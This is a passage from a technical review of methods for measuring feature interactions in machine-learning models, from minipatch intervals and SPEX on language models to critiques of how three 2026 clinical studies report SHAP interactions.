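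Here $n$ is the number of test cases, $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their scores, and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is about 1.64 for a 90 per cent interval.

The other version trains thousands of small models, each on a random "minipatch" of cases and features. To predict a case without feature $j$, it averages the models that saw neither that case nor that feature, so it can use all the data and doesn't need to train new models for each pair. With 10,000 cases and 500 features, scoring the interactions took about three minutes on 11 parallel processes, while the H-statistic and Faith-Shap would have taken more than six days. However, the minipatches limit which interactions the method can find. In the simulations with ten features, each minipatch contained only two, so no single model could learn a three-way interaction.

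Both versions assume that the cases are independent draws from one population and that extreme scores are not too common. The minipatch version also requires an error measure that changes smoothly with the prediction, a limit on how much the small models' predictions can differ, and a large number of minipatches. The number of cases in a minipatch must also grow more slowly than the square root of the sample size. The simulations did not meet this condition because each minipatch contained a fixed 20 per cent of the cases, so its size grew in proportion to the sample. In an application to cocktail recipes, each minipatch contained half of the 15,972 recipes, or about 8,000, while the square root of the sample size is about 126.

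Little and colleagues checked the coverage of 90 per cent intervals for a pair with no interaction in three types of model. The minipatch intervals contained the target slightly more than 90 per cent of the time, and the split-data intervals reached 90 per cent once the sample was large enough. These rates come from 50 simulated datasets, so each has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The results rule out a serious failure under these conditions but not a moderate one.

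The intervals are for the score of models trained on the data at hand, and they reflect the uncertainty from evaluating those models on a limited number of cases. They do not account for how the score could change if the models were trained on a new sample. An interval that excludes zero therefore does not show that the interaction would still appear after refitting on new data. To find out, an analyst would have to repeat the whole procedure on fresh samples.

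Little and colleagues applied the minipatch version to two real datasets, one of them of cocktail recipes. The clearest interactions for predicting a recipe's rating were triple sec with agave syrup, and coffee liqueur with espresso. Cranberry juice with black raspberry liqueur had a fairly high score but a wide interval. The interval reflects only how much the score varies from recipe to recipe, so it doesn't support their suggestion that drinkers may disagree about this combination. They show 40 of the 19,900 possible pairs. If they chose these for their high scores, ordinary 90 per cent intervals would be too optimistic, because the highest of many noisy scores tend to be overestimates.

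The other dataset rates the acceptability of 1,728 cars. One of the strongest interactions was between "4 doors" and "5+ doors", two columns that record different values of the same variable. The score reflects how the two columns together encode the number of doors, and a different coding could change it. It can't mean that the combination makes a car more or less acceptable, because no car has both. Removing all the columns of a variable together would avoid the problem.

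## Tests on text and image networks

Text and images make interaction scores harder to compute and harder to check. A 500-word film review contains 124,750 pairs of words and more than 20 million triples. It is also unclear what it means to remove a word. In a table of patients, a method can replace one person's age with another's, but taking "bad" out of "this movie was not bad" leaves a fragment. Most methods replace the word with a blank token, or part of an image with a black or blurred patch. Such inputs may be rare in the training data, so the scores depend on extrapolation. There is usually no list of true interactions to compare the scores with, since there is no known formula for how, for example, English words combine to make a review favourable.

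Negation shows why interactions matter in text. Suppose a network gives these sentiment scores, invented for illustration:

| Words the network sees | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither word | 0 |
| Only "not" | −1 |
| Only "bad" | −3 |
| "not bad" | +2 |

The interaction is 2 − (−1) − (−3) + 0 = 6. By itself, "bad" lowers the score by 3, but after "not" it raises the score by 3, from −1 to 2. The Shapley value of "bad" is the average of these two effects, which is 0. In a list with one number per word, "not" would therefore get all the credit and "bad" would look irrelevant.

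### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, developed a method for neural networks called Integrated Hessians. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so a method can move gradually from a baseline to the real sentence. Integrated Gradients, the single-feature method mentioned earlier, averages the network's slope along this path. The resulting attribution for feature $i$ is itself a function of all the inputs. Janizek and colleagues therefore apply Integrated Gradients a second time, to measure how much feature $j$ contributed to the attribution of feature $i$:

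$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - b_i)(x_j - b_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f(b + \alpha\beta(x-b))}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

Here $x$ is the input and $b$ is the baseline. The second derivative measures how quickly the effect of one feature changes as the other feature changes, and the integrals add this up along the path. The diagonal entries $\Gamma_{ii}$ have an extra term for the first derivative, and all the entries of the matrix sum to $f(x) - f(b)$.

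The split differs from that of the Shapley-based indices. For the product $x_1x_2$, moving from (0,0) to (1,1), all four entries of the matrix are 1/4, whereas SHAP interaction values would be 0 on the diagonal and 1/2 off it. Each feature gets a main effect of 1/4 even though changing it alone from the baseline does nothing. This happens because both features rise together along the path, and $x_1$ has an effect once $x_2$ is above zero.

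Many networks use ReLU, a piecewise linear function whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the method has to be modified for them. Janizek and colleagues provide both this modification and a version that averages over many baselines from the training data, for cases without a natural single baseline.

One demonstration of Integrated Hessians uses the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model, rated it positive with 98.2 per cent confidence, while a simpler network trained from scratch rated it negative with 97.6 per cent confidence. Integrated Hessians found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, but mostly negative interactions in the simpler network, such as between "movie" and "bad". This difference is a plausible reason for the opposite predictions, but one sentence isn't enough to confirm it.

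### Archipelago

Archipelago, from Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, separates finding interactions from scoring them. Its detector, ArchDetect, computes the discrete derivative of each pair in only two contexts, one where all the other features have their real values and one where they all have baseline values. It squares the two results and averages them. The analyst keeps the highest-ranked pairs and merges those that overlap, so that "not" with "bad" and "very" with "bad" become the group "not very bad". ArchAttribute then scores each group $I$ by showing the network only that group:

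$$\phi(I) = f(x_I, b_{-I}) - f(b)$$

Checking only two contexts keeps the number of model calls proportional to the square of the number of features, but some interactions appear only in other contexts. In the alarm rule that needs three of five warning signs, a pair's discrete derivative is zero in both contexts, so ArchDetect would give every pair a score of zero. Tsang and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because a blank token has no meaning that could combine with real words. In their tests on the language model BERT and an image network, adding a third context changed the top-ranked pairs relatively little.

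Tsang and colleagues also tested ArchDetect on four formulas with known interactions, and it ranked the pairs perfectly on all four. On three of them, the competing methods mostly did little better than chance. But Tsang and colleagues designed those three around the contexts that ArchDetect checks, so the result shows that the detector works as intended but doesn't show that it would outperform the other methods on other formulas.

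For "not bad", ArchAttribute gives +2, the sum of the two main effects and the interaction (−1 − 3 + 6). Tsang and colleagues prefer this number because an interaction by itself can have a confusing sign. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a score by 3, but together they lower it by only 4 because the review is already clearly negative. The interaction is −4 + 3 + 3 = +2, which is positive even though both words are negative, because the second word lowers the score less than the first. ArchAttribute gives −4, the combined effect of the two words. Janizek and colleagues reply, correctly, that a group's total contribution is a different quantity from an interaction, and the difference matters when interpreting the tests below.

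### Languages with a known grammar

An artificial language can substitute for a list of true interactions, because its rules make particular symbols depend on each other. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks to distinguish valid strings from strings with one altered symbol, until the networks made no errors on training or test data. In one language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random. In the other, two types of brackets must be properly nested, as in "([])".

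For each symbol, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked its interactions with all the other symbols and recorded the position of the one the grammar requires. A score of 1 means it always ranked first, and random rankings would average about 0.5. They also applied the test to RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are grammatical, by checking whether each word interacted most strongly with its parent in a dependency tree, which links each word to the one it grammatically depends on. Group ablation, the simplest method in the table, measures how the output changes when both symbols are removed.

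| Method | Identical symbols: zeros | Identical symbols: valid strings | Identical symbols: altered strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other type | English: zeros | English: padding token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | not tested | not tested |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
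| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The column headings name the baseline, and changing the baseline often affects the score more than changing the method. On the first language, Integrated Hessians scores 1.00 with baselines from valid strings and 0.31 with baselines from altered ones, while Archipelago scores higher with the altered strings. Jumelet and Zuidema's results thus show a perfect score for each method with one of the baselines, although they conclude that both methods consistently fail to find the correct interactions.

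The best baseline for the bracket language replaces each bracket with the other type. Replacing one bracket of a matching pair makes the string invalid, and replacing its partner as well makes it valid again. If the network outputs 1 for valid strings and 0 for others, the discrete derivative of the pair is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 when the other brackets stay as they are. This baseline is tailored to the grammar and has no obvious equivalent in English. Conditional replacement came close without such tailoring, with scores of 0.99 for both Shapley-based methods. It requires knowing which strings are likely given the visible symbols, which was possible here only because the language is so small.

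Perfect accuracy alone does not prove that the network learned the intended rule. Altering one bracket always makes the numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type unequal, so a network could detect every altered string by counting, without tracking which brackets match. The perfect ranks suggest that the network did more than count, because a network that only counted would treat all closing brackets of the same type alike. But this reasoning uses the scores to establish what the network learned, which the test was supposed to check independently.

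The results did not carry over clearly to English. The zero baseline was poor for brackets but gave the Shapley-based methods their best results on RoBERTa. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem, but also suggest that RoBERTa may use grammatical dependencies less than they expected. A word's parent is often close to it in the sentence, so a method that favoured neighbouring words could score above 0.5 without detecting grammar. Scores were lower for longer sentences and correlated only weakly (0.14) with RoBERTa's judgement of whether a sentence was acceptable.

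### Agreement with human labels

Tsang and colleagues used human annotations as another substitute. For text, they took film reviews in which people had rated the sentiment of individual phrases, and correlated these ratings with the scores each method gave the same phrases when explaining BERT. For images, they used photographs in which people had outlined and named the objects. They measured how consistently segments showing the object the network had recognised scored higher than other segments, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

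| Method | Correlation with phrase ratings | Agreement with image labels |
|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, summed over the group | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.13 | not applicable |
| Shapley interaction index | −0.02 | 0.53 |

These figures cover only the highest and lowest 10 per cent of each method's scores, although Tsang and colleagues report similar results for the rest. Methods that couldn't handle larger groups were run only on pairs, so the rows do not all cover the same phrases.

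The larger problem is that people rated the meaning of the whole phrase. A rating for "bad, awful" should be negative, like ArchAttribute's −4, while the correct interaction in the example was +2. The low correlations of the last three methods therefore do not show that they measured interactions badly. For a two-word phrase with the same baseline, adding the pure main effects to the interaction would give exactly ArchAttribute's score.

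Human labels also cannot show whether an explanation is faithful to the network. If an image classifier recognises a boat by the water around it, a faithful explanation should highlight the water, and so not match a human label that outlines the boat. In the published conference version, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu more accurately call the quality they measured coherence, meaning consistency with what people already believe. Coherence may be useful in an explanation, but a coherent explanation can hide the errors an auditor is looking for.

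### SPEX and the prediction of masked outputs

The third substitute needs no grammar or human labels. An analyst hides many random sets of words, records the network's outputs, and checks whether the explanation predicts them. For an explanation that predicts $\hat v(S)$ when the network sees the words in $S$, the usual measure is the share of variance explained:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S (v(S) - \hat v(S))^2}{\sum_S (v(S) - \bar v)^2}$$

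where $\bar v$ is the average output. A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that does worse than always predicting the average has a negative score.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use this measure to test a method for inputs of up to about 1,000 features. SPEX writes the outputs as a Fourier series over sets of words:

$$v(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

Each coefficient $F(T)$ is added if an even number of the words in $T$ are visible and subtracted otherwise. In the "not bad" example, the coefficients are −0.5 for the constant, −1 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 1.5 for the pair. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives its Banzhaf interaction of 6. Leaving the pair out gives the best additive explanation, which has an R² of only 0.31.

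With 1,000 words there are $2^{1000}$ coefficients, but SPEX assumes that nearly all are close to zero and that the large ones involve few words. It finds them in three steps:

1. It hides words in three separate regular patterns. Each pattern combines the unknown coefficients into a small number of sums, 256 in the main experiments, so every coefficient falls into one sum per pattern. Because few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
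2. It repeats each pattern with selected words switched between hidden and visible. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of switched words, so the sequence of signs identifies the set. Kang and colleagues choose the switches with an error-correcting code from digital communications, so that the set is still identifiable when smaller coefficients make some signs wrong.
3. It subtracts each interaction it has found from the sums that contain it, one per pattern, which can reveal further interactions, and continues until it finds no more.

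In the main experiments, SPEX made 16,128 model calls for inputs with 8 to 11 features and 43,008 for those with 974 to 1,992. Kang and colleagues then tested the explanations on 10,000 random masks per input. The table shows the average R² for film reviews classified by DistilBERT.

| Words in the review | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Best feasible Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
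| 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.90 |
| 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 | not feasible |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 | not feasible |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | not feasible |

The perfect score for the shortest reviews is expected, because 11 words have only 2,048 subsets, far fewer than the number of calls SPEX made. For reviews of more than 63 words, the other interaction methods in the comparison were too slow to run, and SPEX was clearly more accurate than the methods that score words one at a time.

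The advantage was smaller on some harder tasks. Kang and colleagues also explained the answers that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, gave to questions about a text. On HotpotQA, where the answer requires combining sentences from several articles, SPEX had an R² of 0.63 for inputs of 64 to 127 sentences, compared with 0.53 for LIME. For 16 to 31 sentences, Faith-Banzhaf did slightly better, with an R² of 0.72 compared with 0.67 for SPEX. On DROP, which requires counting or arithmetic, SPEX had an R² of 0.55 for passages of 512 to 1,023 words, compared with 0.48 for the best single-word method.

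### Fewer calls with ProxySPEX

Making tens of thousands of calls to a large model takes a lot of computation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a set of words has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. It hides random sets of words, trains boosted trees to predict the model's outputs from which words are visible, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients. Boosted trees suit hierarchical interactions because they add one split at a time. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

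| Task | Features per input |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 256–512 words |
| HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences |
| DROP | 256–512 words |
| Matching images with captions | 60–85 image patches and words |

Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ calls for an input with $n$ features, or 4,096 to 16,384 calls for 256 words. They report that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many calls as SPEX for the same accuracy on the sentiment and image tasks. Total computing time fell by less, about threefold and fivefold respectively, because training the trees also takes time. Averaged over the tasks, ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 per cent more accurate than the LASSO, a regression that here gave each feature a single score. It is unclear which model produced the HotpotQA and DROP results, since the main text refers to versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters and the appendix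 to the 3-billion version.

The evidence for hierarchy comes from 20 sentiment inputs and 20 image inputs. For each large coefficient, Butler and colleagues calculated the share of subsets with one feature fewer that also had large coefficients. The average share was above 80 per cent. This measure is generous, because the constant always counts as 100 per cent and, if the constant is large, so does every large single-feature coefficient. In the "not bad" example, the three nonzero coefficients average 83 per cent, even though the coefficient for "bad" is zero. Under a stricter measure, which requires every subset to have a large coefficient, the hierarchy weakened as they included more coefficients, though they still consider it strong.

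The method loses its advantage when interactions are not hierarchical. Butler and colleagues simulated a function with ten interactions, each among five features, and no lower-order terms, and boosted trees performed poorly on it. Such a failure would show up as a low R² on new masks, so an analyst should check R² for each input instead of relying on an average from other texts.

### What accuracy on masked inputs proves

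A high R² shows that the explanation describes the value function, the model's response to partly hidden inputs. The average squared error over all masks equals the sum of the squared errors in the Fourier coefficients. If R² is 0.76, as for reviews of 256 to 511 words, the unexplained 24 per cent of the variance could come from thousands of tiny interactions or from one large one. Errors also grow when an analyst converts the coefficients into other scores. An error of 0.1 in a pair's Fourier coefficient becomes an error of 0.4 in its Banzhaf interaction, and the same error for a set of five words becomes 3.2.

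The choice of masks also limits what the test covers. If each word has an even chance of being hidden, about 95 per cent of the masks for a 400-word review hide between 180 and 220 words. The test therefore gives very little information about the effect of removing one or two words from the complete review, which a reader would probably want to know. The choice of masks also partly explains SHAP's negative scores. Shapley values must add up to the prediction for the full text and give extra weight to masks that hide very few or nearly all of the words, so they are not designed to predict outputs for half-hidden texts. LIME also gives more weight to masks that hide few words, but it does not have to match the full prediction exactly.

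Even a perfect R² would not show that the model uses the same interactions on ordinary text. People do not write reviews with half the words replaced by "unknown" tokens, and the model may respond to the tokens themselves. Random test masks hide words in the same way as the masks used to build the explanation, so testing on them cannot reveal this problem. Repeating the test with another kind of replacement would show whether the interactions depend on the token, and Jumelet and Zuidema's results suggest that they often do.

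This objection is weaker when the purpose is to remove parts of the model. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to decide which attention heads (components that pass information between words) to remove from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They switched off random subsets of 96 heads, measured the model's accuracy on 120 history questions, and used the results to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the reduced models were more accurate than those chosen with the LASSO. Predicting a reduced model's accuracy is the right test here because the aim is to produce such a model. However, with 111 questions, a single answer changes the accuracy by almost a percentage point.

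For ordinary text, a more convincing check is to edit the input so that it still reads naturally. Kang and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. A final sentence adds that pulling it might cause physical strain. This should make the correct answer easier, but SPEX gave many words in that sentence negative scores, while the SHAP values were mixed. When Kang and colleagues deleted the sentence, the model's accuracy rose from 11.8 to 20.8 per cent. The remaining text was a normal question, so the result supports the negative SPEX scores without relying on masks. However, the test covers only one prompt and measures the sentence's total effect, not any particular interaction within it.

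## How applied studies report interactions and how readers understand them

Three clinical papers from 2026 report interaction scores for their prediction models in quite different ways. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery* (Nishino, Mase and colleagues, 2026) predicts serious complications within 30 days for 35,702 adults at three Japanese hospitals. *Explainable artificial intelligence for personalized prognosis in pancreatic cancer* (Tsai, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) models the survival of 8,864 patients in Taiwan's cancer registry. (These are not the Tsai and colleagues who proposed Faith-Shap.) *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* (Nahar, Siam and colleagues, 2026) uses about a thousand public patient records. The three papers illustrate what reporting can get right or wrong, but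 they are not a random sample and don't show how common any practice is.

| | Postoperative complications | Pancreatic cancer | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output explained | Log-odds, before calibration | Log hazard ratio | Mostly probability |
| Replacement rule | Tree explainer, rule not named | Tree explainer, rule not named | Not named |
| Interaction display | Heatmap of average absolute scores | Ranking of pairs, then plots of the strongest | Ordinary SHAP values coloured by a second feature |
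| Confidence intervals | For predictive performance | For hazard ratios | None for interactions |

If the first two teams used the branch weights of Lundberg and colleagues, their scores approximate conditional replacement, and correlation between features can appear as interaction. For example, operation length and the patient's fluid balance are a prominent pair in the surgical data, but longer operations usually involve more fluid, so part of the pair's interaction score may only correct for double counting.

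### Averages, masks and a list of fifteen

Nishino and colleagues computed SHAP interaction values for two kinds of boosted trees and averaged their absolute values over patients. Their heatmap shows the 15 predictors with the largest interaction totals and blanks out every average below the 80th percentile. They state all these choices, so a reader can work out what the heatmap leaves out.

Absolute values keep positive and negative interactions from cancelling, so the average shows which pairs a model uses, but not the direction of an interaction or which patients it affects. The average is 0.05 if the interaction is 0.5 for one patient in ten and zero for everyone else, and also if it is +0.05 for half the patients and −0.05 for the other half. Operation length and albumin, a blood protein, are another prominent pair, but a surgeon cannot tell from the heatmap whether low albumin increases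 or decreases the risk that a long operation adds.

The mask selects interactions by rank, not by absolute size. The full model's 43 predictors form 903 pairs, and an 80th-percentile cut over all of them keeps about 180, even if every interaction is negligible. A blank cell means that the interaction is weaker than the strongest fifth, not that it is zero.

Choosing predictors by their totals can also leave out the strongest pair. A predictor with one interaction of 0.10 and no others has a total of 0.10, while a predictor with 42 interactions of 0.005 has a total of 0.21. The totals sum absolute values, so small spurious interactions add up instead of cancelling.

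Nishino and colleagues explained predictions for patients the model had not seen, which is a good feature of the design. They trained each model on data from two hospitals, explained its predictions for patients from the third, and pooled the results. The heatmap for each algorithm therefore combines three fitted models, but it doesn't show whether they agreed.

Tsai, Chiang and colleagues also ranked pairs by average absolute score, but correctly doubled the scores, since the SHAP matrix splits each pair's interaction between two cells. They then plotted the strongest pairs, which shows the direction of the interactions that absolute scores leave out. For example, chemotherapy was associated with a hazard ratio for death of 0.460 in adenocarcinoma, the most dangerous type in their model, but had only a limited association in neuroendocrine tumours.

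The plots don't isolate the pair, however, because they add up the ordinary SHAP values of both features, which include shares of interactions with other features, such as cancer stage. If treated and untreated patients differ in stage, some of the difference the plots show between them comes from those interactions with stage.

The figures are also ratios, so the group with the best ratio is not necessarily the one with the most deaths avoided. In this model, surgery has its strongest association with lower mortality in early disease. But halving a hazard of 0.2 deaths per year lowers it by 0.1, while cutting a hazard of 1.6 by a quarter lowers it by 0.4.

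### Coloured plots, bends and tilted contours

Nahar and colleagues label one figure "SHAP interaction values", but it plots each feature's ordinary SHAP value against the feature's own value, with points coloured by a second feature. Such a plot can show that some interaction exists. Under marginal replacement, a feature that acts alone has the same SHAP value for everyone with the same value of that feature, so any vertical spread at a given feature value comes from interactions.

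The colour is much weaker evidence about which feature is the partner. In the product model $x_1x_2$, with independent, normally distributed features of mean 0 and variance 1, the SHAP value of $x_1$ equals $x_2$ for people with $x_1 = 2$. Suppose the points are coloured by a third feature that the model does not use but that has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_2$. Among these people, those with a value of 1 on the third feature have an average SHAP value of 0.8, and those with −1 have an average of −0.8. The colours separate clearly, although the third feature does not interact with any other feature in the model.

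In the heart data, ST slope and oldpeak both describe the same segment of an exercise electrocardiogram, and they have the strongest positive correlation of any two features. ST slope determines the colour in many of the panels, and Nahar and colleagues conclude that it changes how age, maximum heart rate and other features affect the outcome. Because the two features are correlated, some of those interactions may be interactions with oldpeak instead. Eleven features have only 2,048 subsets, so the study could have computed exact interaction scores for every pair.

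Readers also wrongly infer interactions from bends in one-feature partial dependence curves. For example, when the curve for age rises and then falls a little, they conclude that the effect of age depends on other features. A curve can bend without any interaction, as it does for the model $x_1^2$, and it can be flat even when features interact, as in the product model above.

The two-feature plots raise a similar problem. The plot of ST slope and exercise-induced chest pain has diagonal contours, which Nahar and colleagues interpret as each making the other worse. But the sum $x_1 + x_2$ also has diagonal contours, and it contains no interaction. To find an interaction in such a plot, a reader has to check whether the same step in one feature changes the prediction by different amounts at different levels of the other. Nahar and colleagues do mark where data are scarce and warn that the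 contours are less reliable there.

It is also unclear which reference population their SHAP values use. They describe the starting value in two plots as the model's average output, but it is 0.594 in one and 0.664 in the other. A different reference population can change an interaction's size and even its sign.

### Included in the total, missing from the display

Some authors credit SHAP with accounting for interactions. A feature's Shapley value includes a share of every interaction the feature takes part in, but does not show that share separately. Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025) correctly note in *FINCH* that the calculation accounts for interactions but the user cannot see them.

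Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) illustrate a possible consequence of this confusion in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*. They trained a model to predict diabetes on 100,000 clinical records merged with 253,680 telephone survey responses. Among 12 features, SHAP ranked self-reported high blood pressure first and permutation importance ranked it last. Kishore and Navaneethan attribute the first rank to interactions with high cholesterol and with diagnosed hypertension, and argue that permutation importance misses such effects.

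The feature's SHAP score of 0.0412 combines its main effect with its interactions, so the score can't show that an interaction explains why one method ranks the feature first and the other ranks it last. Permutation importance also captures interactions, because shuffling a feature breaks them. An interaction alone therefore doesn't explain the difference in ranking.

The data rule out the explanation for diagnosed hypertension. The survey has no diagnoses, and the clinical records have no survey answers. Kishore and Navaneethan filled each gap with the column's median, so everyone missing a value got the same one. As a result, the real records can contain at most three of the four combinations of the two blood-pressure features. Estimating an interaction requires comparing all four, so any interaction the model has between these features comes from extrapolation or from the synthetic cases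 added in training.

High cholesterol and high blood pressure come from the same survey, so they could interact. Checking this would require pairwise scores.

Kishore and Navaneethan explain the low permutation rank partly by saying that high blood pressure is constant for 71.7 per cent of the test set. But that is roughly the share of records that come from the survey, which has real answers rather than filled-in values. To their credit, they document how they filled the gaps and keep the two blood-pressure features separate, which lets readers find the problem.

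### Stable rankings and very narrow intervals

Tsai, Chiang and colleagues noticed that feature pairs with similar scores can swap ranks when the model is retrained with the same settings. They trained it 15 times on the same patients and averaged the interaction values, stopping when further runs hardly changed the ranking. This is better than reporting one arbitrary fit.

Their stopping rule compares each running average with the one before it. The fifteenth run has a weight of only one fifteenth, so successive averages become similar even if the individual runs disagree. The rule shows that the average has settled, but not how much the interaction varies between fits or what would happen with new patients.

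They also compared the rankings with those from five versions of the data in which they had filled in missing values. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.95 for single features and 0.89 for interactions. If there were no ties, about 2.5 per cent of feature pairs and about 5.5 per cent of interaction pairs changed order. The interaction ranking was fairly robust to the missing data, though less so than the feature ranking.

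The confidence intervals are harder to accept. For surgery, the hazard ratio is 0.468, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.467 to 0.470. A rough check is to ask how precise an ordinary survival regression could be. If $D$ patients die and half of all patients had surgery, the standard error of the log hazard ratio is about

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{D}}$$

Even if all 8,864 patients had died, the standard error on the log scale would be 0.021, and the interval would run from about 0.45 to 0.49. The published interval is roughly 13 times narrower on the log scale, probably because the 1,000 bootstrap resamples varied which patients' SHAP values entered the average but left the fitted models unchanged. The same problem would affect the intervals for subgroups, such as 0.455 to 0.464 for chemotherapy in adenocarcinoma. Such intervals measure the precision of the model's average explanation and give very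 little information about how precisely the association in patients is known.

Tsai, Chiang and colleagues do call their interactions exploratory, partly because they picked the strongest from a long list.

### Whether the interactions improve the predictions

In two of the papers, logistic regression performed about as well as boosted trees using the same predictors. Their interaction sections leave out this comparison, which is useful because logistic regression adds its terms in log-odds, so without product terms it has no interactions on the scale of the surgical heatmap.

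| Model, with all 43 predictors | Ranking accuracy (AUROC) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.810 | 0.078 |
| XGBoost | 0.817 | 0.079 |
| LightGBM | 0.813 | 0.080 |

AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient with complications than to one without, and the Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. The heatmap describes interactions in models that predict hardly better than a model without interactions. The interaction scores may still describe the boosted trees accurately, but they are weak evidence that the same interactions exist in patients. At one of the three hospitals, the trees' probabilities were much better calibrated than the logistic regression's, so the trees' extra flexibility may have helped there.

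In the pancreatic study, adding all two-way interactions to a survival regression barely changed its performance, even though the fitting procedure could drop terms that did not help. XGBoost predicted better than both regressions, but this advantage need not come from interactions, because XGBoost can also fit curves, such as the U-shaped relationship it found between body-mass index and mortality. Testing boosted trees with a single split each, which can fit curves but no interactions in the log hazard, would have shown whether the advantage came from curves or interactions.

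A more basic problem with the heart-disease model is that its data apparently still contained duplicates. Nahar and colleagues write that they removed 272 duplicates from 1,190 records, leaving 918. But their test accuracy of 93.697 per cent corresponds to 223 correct predictions out of 238, and 238 is a fifth of 1,190. A fifth of 918 would be about 184. The accuracies of four of the five comparison models also correspond to whole numbers of correct predictions out of 238. If the duplicates were still there, some test patients probably also appeared in the training set, which would inflate the accuracy and weaken any conclusions about heart disease drawn from the model's interactions.

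### From the model to the patient

Nishino and colleagues state that SHAP and interaction values are not causal effects. They are less careful when discussing albumin, whose high ranking they describe as "confirming its role as a baseline determinant of surgical stress tolerance". Albumin would rank just as high if low levels were only a marker of serious illness.

The pancreatic study has the most thorough caveats. In it, chemotherapy has a stronger association with survival in older patients, up to about age 65. The published slopes imply a hazard ratio of roughly 0.74 at age 45 and 0.49 at 65. The treatment may work better in older people, or doctors may give chemotherapy to older patients only when they are relatively fit, which would produce the same interaction even if the drugs worked equally well at every age. Tsai, Chiang and colleagues list frailty among the unmeasured differences.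 They also point out that patients have to survive long enough to be treated, which makes treatment look better than it is, and that nearly everyone with one rare tumour type had surgery without chemotherapy, so the data cannot separate the effect of tumour type from that of treatment.

Even so, they suggest that clinicians could use SHAP values to show a patient how changes in smoking duration or body-mass index might influence prognosis. But no patient can reduce the time already spent smoking, and they themselves note that a low body-mass index may be a result of the cancer.

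Nahar and colleagues go further by presenting counterfactuals, small changes to a patient's features that would change the prediction, as possible goals for doctors and patients. Their example lowers oldpeak, which is a sign of heart disease, not a treatment. Another counterfactual changes a patient's prediction to low risk by changing sex and blood pressure and lowering maximum heart rate to 3.95 standard deviations below the mean. That is about 39 beats per minute by the paper's summary statistics, and the lowest value in the data is 60. They do warn that some changes are impossible or clinically inappropriate, and they recommend using such results mainly for auditing.

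Kishore and Navaneethan warn that a screening system reporting only permutation importance would give too little priority to monitoring blood pressure, but their warning depends on an interaction they did not measure.

### What readers make of interactions

These papers assume that doctors can use what they display. The evidence on readers is thin, and it comes mostly from machine-learning specialists.

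Tan and colleagues compared additive explanations of whole models with non-additive ones, such as decision trees. The non-additive explanations tended to describe the models more accurately, but machine-learning practitioners made better use of the additive ones in a range of tasks. The practitioners neither distrusted the additive curves as oversimplified, as can happen with linear explanations, nor found them overwhelming, as can happen with large trees. The result does not isolate the effect of showing interactions, because curves and trees also look very different.

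Kleinau and colleagues tested FINCH, a display built specifically for interactions. It starts with a curve of the average prediction against one feature. The user then adds other features one at a time, and each time FINCH redraws the curve using only real cases similar to the one whose prediction is being explained. In data on bicycle rentals, the curve for the hour of the day has peaks at the rush hours. Restricting the data to weekends removes the peaks, and restricting it further to winter lowers the curve.

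An optional view in FINCH separates main effects from interactions. It shifts the previous curve up or down by the new feature's average effect and colours the remaining gap as interaction. Five machine-learning experts tried the tool. After a guided introduction with the bicycle data, they worked independently on a diabetes dataset, answering questions and thinking aloud. They gave FINCH a usability score of 82 out of 100. All five struggled with the optional view, though three eventually felt they understood it.

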